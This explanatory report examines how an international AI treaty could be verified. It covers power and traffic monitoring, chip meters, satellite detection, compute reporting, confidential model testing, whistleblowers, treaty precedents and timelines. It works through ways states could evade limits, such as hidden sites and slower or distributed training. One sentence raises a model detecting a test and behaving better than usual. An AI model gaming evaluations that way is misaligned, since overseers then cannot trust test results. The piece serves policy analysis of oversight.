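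Inspectors could not tell by looking at a running machine whether it was training a forbidden model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) drafts a treaty under which inspectors would continuously measure a data centre's power, heat and network traffic. The equipment for doing this without exposing trade secrets is immature. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the traffic for both sides to check later, but offers only a schematic design.

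Engineers could instead build meters into the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Experts disagree even about whether such hardware could work between rival states. The Scientific Advisory Board reported estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

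Governments would rely heavily on satellites to find undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One researcher's software recognised every data centre above that size in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same coolers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A government that deliberately concealed a site might hide 10,000 chips, and conceivably 100,000.

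Developers could also report large training runs in advance to their government or an international body, and the company renting out the computers would confirm the notice before supplying them. The Scientific Advisory Board considers this scheme technically feasible. But a lab that owned its data centre would have no outside supplier to check it, and others could rent computers in a country outside the agreement or divide the work among several suppliers. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy when customers cooperate, according to Ansari, but researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

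Outside testers could test the model itself. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined that used confidential computing. Both sides inspect a test program, which then runs on protected hardware and reveals only the result, without showing the tester the model or the company the questions. Keeping the questions secret is important because a company could train its model to pass questions it knew, and a test on biological weapons may contain dangerous information.

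Harack thinks testers could already use this method widely for commercial models, but he doubts it would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. For state secrets, he proposes a neutral data centre that both sides guard, as part of a system that would take a few years to develop. Even perfect security would not help if a country kept a model from the testers, or if a model detected the test and behaved better than usual.

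Employees might report violations that technical monitoring misses. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider it ready to use, though they call its effectiveness unclear. If 500 people know about a secret training run and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 92 percent. If only 50 people know, it falls to 22 percent. A government could keep the number small, choose loyal staff and threaten their families, and it will need fewer people as AI does more of the research.

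Several imperfect checks may be enough when combined. Three independent checks that each had a 30 percent chance of catching a cheat would together catch one 66 percent of the time, more than the 50 percent needed in the first version of the race. But the checks would not be fully independent, since a government that hid its data centre well would probably also choose its staff carefully.

### The chips needed for one large training run

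Many proposals set a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. California's law, for example, applies above 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or roughly 40 percent of its top speed. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so a developer that wanted to complete 10²⁶ operations in that time would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000 chips.

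By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, the chips for one large AI training run would draw about 32 megawatts. A satellite would probably find them if they were all at one undisguised site. But Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that a million chips are untraced, which would be enough for about 30 such runs at once.

A country could cheat with fewer chips by training more slowly. Spread over a year, the same training would need about 7,900 chips, which would draw roughly 8 megawatts and might go undetected by satellites. But a country that cheats to get ahead gains less if its model arrives nine months later.

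Better chips make a run of this size easier to hide. If a new chip did four times as much useful work, the 90-day run would need only 8,000 of them. The site's power use would probably fall by less than three-quarters, because faster chips tend to use more electricity.

Better algorithms weaken the limit in a different way, by reducing the number of operations needed for a given ability. Suppose that developers halve that number every year. After three years, they could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with an eighth of the operations. That training run would be well below the limit, so they could do it openly. With the faster chips as well, they would need only about 1,000 chips for 90 days.

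Ansari notes that developers can also get around a training limit by improving a model after its initial training or having it learn from a larger model's answers. Another way is to give a finished model more computing time for each problem. Start-ups have also trained fairly small models on computers spread across continents, which could eventually make it unnecessary to gather the chips in one place.

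Governments could respond by lowering the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared proposals that would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. About 320 H100 chips could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in 90 days, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s. That would bring many universities and ordinary companies under supervision. In 2023 the world had an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

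Better algorithms make training cheaper, which undermines some agreements more than others. Cheaper training could defeat an agreement meant to stop anyone from building a model that can help design a biological weapon. If the aim is to keep two rivals roughly level, better algorithms help both of them, and the country with far more chips still has an advantage that the other can try to measure.

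### What earlier treaties required

Guterres again cited aviation and nuclear energy as models in November, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The table compares treaties in those fields with the ozone agreement and the Council of Europe's AI convention. Each period starts from the first formal proposal or official preparatory work, so its length is approximate.

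| Agreement | From proposal to force | Who checks | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | 3½ years for the International Atomic Energy Agency (1953–1957); 8 years for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1961–1970) | International inspectors, mainly in countries without nuclear weapons | About 190 in the treaty |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | 7½ years (1981–1989) | Countries report their own production and trade | 198, including the EU |
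| Chicago Convention on civil aviation | 2½ years (1944–1947) | A UN agency audits national authorities, which inspect airlines | 193 |
| Council of Europe's AI convention | More than 7 years so far (since 2019) | Members report on how they carry it out; no international inspectors | Not in force; 21 signatories and one ratification by late October 2026 |

Nuclear inspectors have the strongest powers of the four, but at first they concentrated on sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while accepting regular inspections. In 1997 governments agreed on a protocol that gave inspectors wider access, but countries can still decline to join it. An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres could also miss secret ones.

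An inspection system for AI would need a different aim from nuclear safeguards. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that nuclear safeguards exist to ensure that nobody diverts civilian technology to military use. A civilian AI model can be dangerous even if it stays with the company that built it, so inspectors would have to assess the model as well as count the hardware.

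The ozone treaty has worked without inspectors, partly because scientists can measure the banned chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one chemical and later traced much of it to eastern China. AI training leaves no such evidence in the atmosphere. Manufacturers could also develop substitutes for the chemicals, whereas a country that gives up a more capable model may have nothing equally useful to replace it.

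The aviation treaty came fastest of these, because airlines could hardly fly abroad without one. Even so, the Soviet Union did not join until 1970, and the UN's aviation agency did not begin compulsory safety audits until 1999. Governments set common standards long before they let outsiders check compliance.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the closest precedent in subject matter. Governments adopted it in May 2024, but it needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members, as Wahl notes in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no other ratification. Because the EU is not a Council member, four more signatories must ratify it, including at least three members. The United States, Britain and Japan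 have signed, but China has not.

Governments can choose how to apply the convention to private companies, and they have chosen differently. The EU will apply it through the AI Act. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". Undemanding terms helped governments finish the text, but ratification has been slow.

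### Whether a year is long enough

The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that, on the day he set the deadline, Guterres suggested countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Governments could put these in a treaty or, to avoid the need for ratification, in a political framework.

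Rival states could probably agree on a political framework by November 2027. In 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety less than five months after Britain announced the summit that produced it. The declaration recognised the risk of catastrophic harm but imposed no specific duties. A more useful framework would define a serious incident and a common set of tests. It could also cover near misses, which Guterres mentioned in Barbados, according to Xinhua. Airlines have learned a great deal from near-miss reports.

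The framework could also include some checking. Avellar and Grunewald chose methods that governments could introduce in about a year, and volunteers could try confidential model tests sooner. Governments would learn from these trials what inspectors can find before any treaty requires such tests. The main obstacle is political, since Trump rejects global AI rules.

A treaty with inspections is very unlikely to be in force by then. If it took as long as the agreements in the table that took effect, it would start between mid-2029 and early 2035. If companies began developing meters built into chips now, the meters would become widespread between 2032 and the end of 2034, according to an estimate that Ansari cites. Governments that waited for a finished treaty before funding this research would add that development time to the delay.

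A narrower treaty could take effect much faster. The convention on reporting nuclear accidents took effect in October 1986, six months after Chernobyl. It needed the consent of only three states and created no inspectors. Governments could adopt a similar convention for AI incidents by Guterres's deadline, but it would bind only the countries that joined and would not stop them from racing to develop AI.
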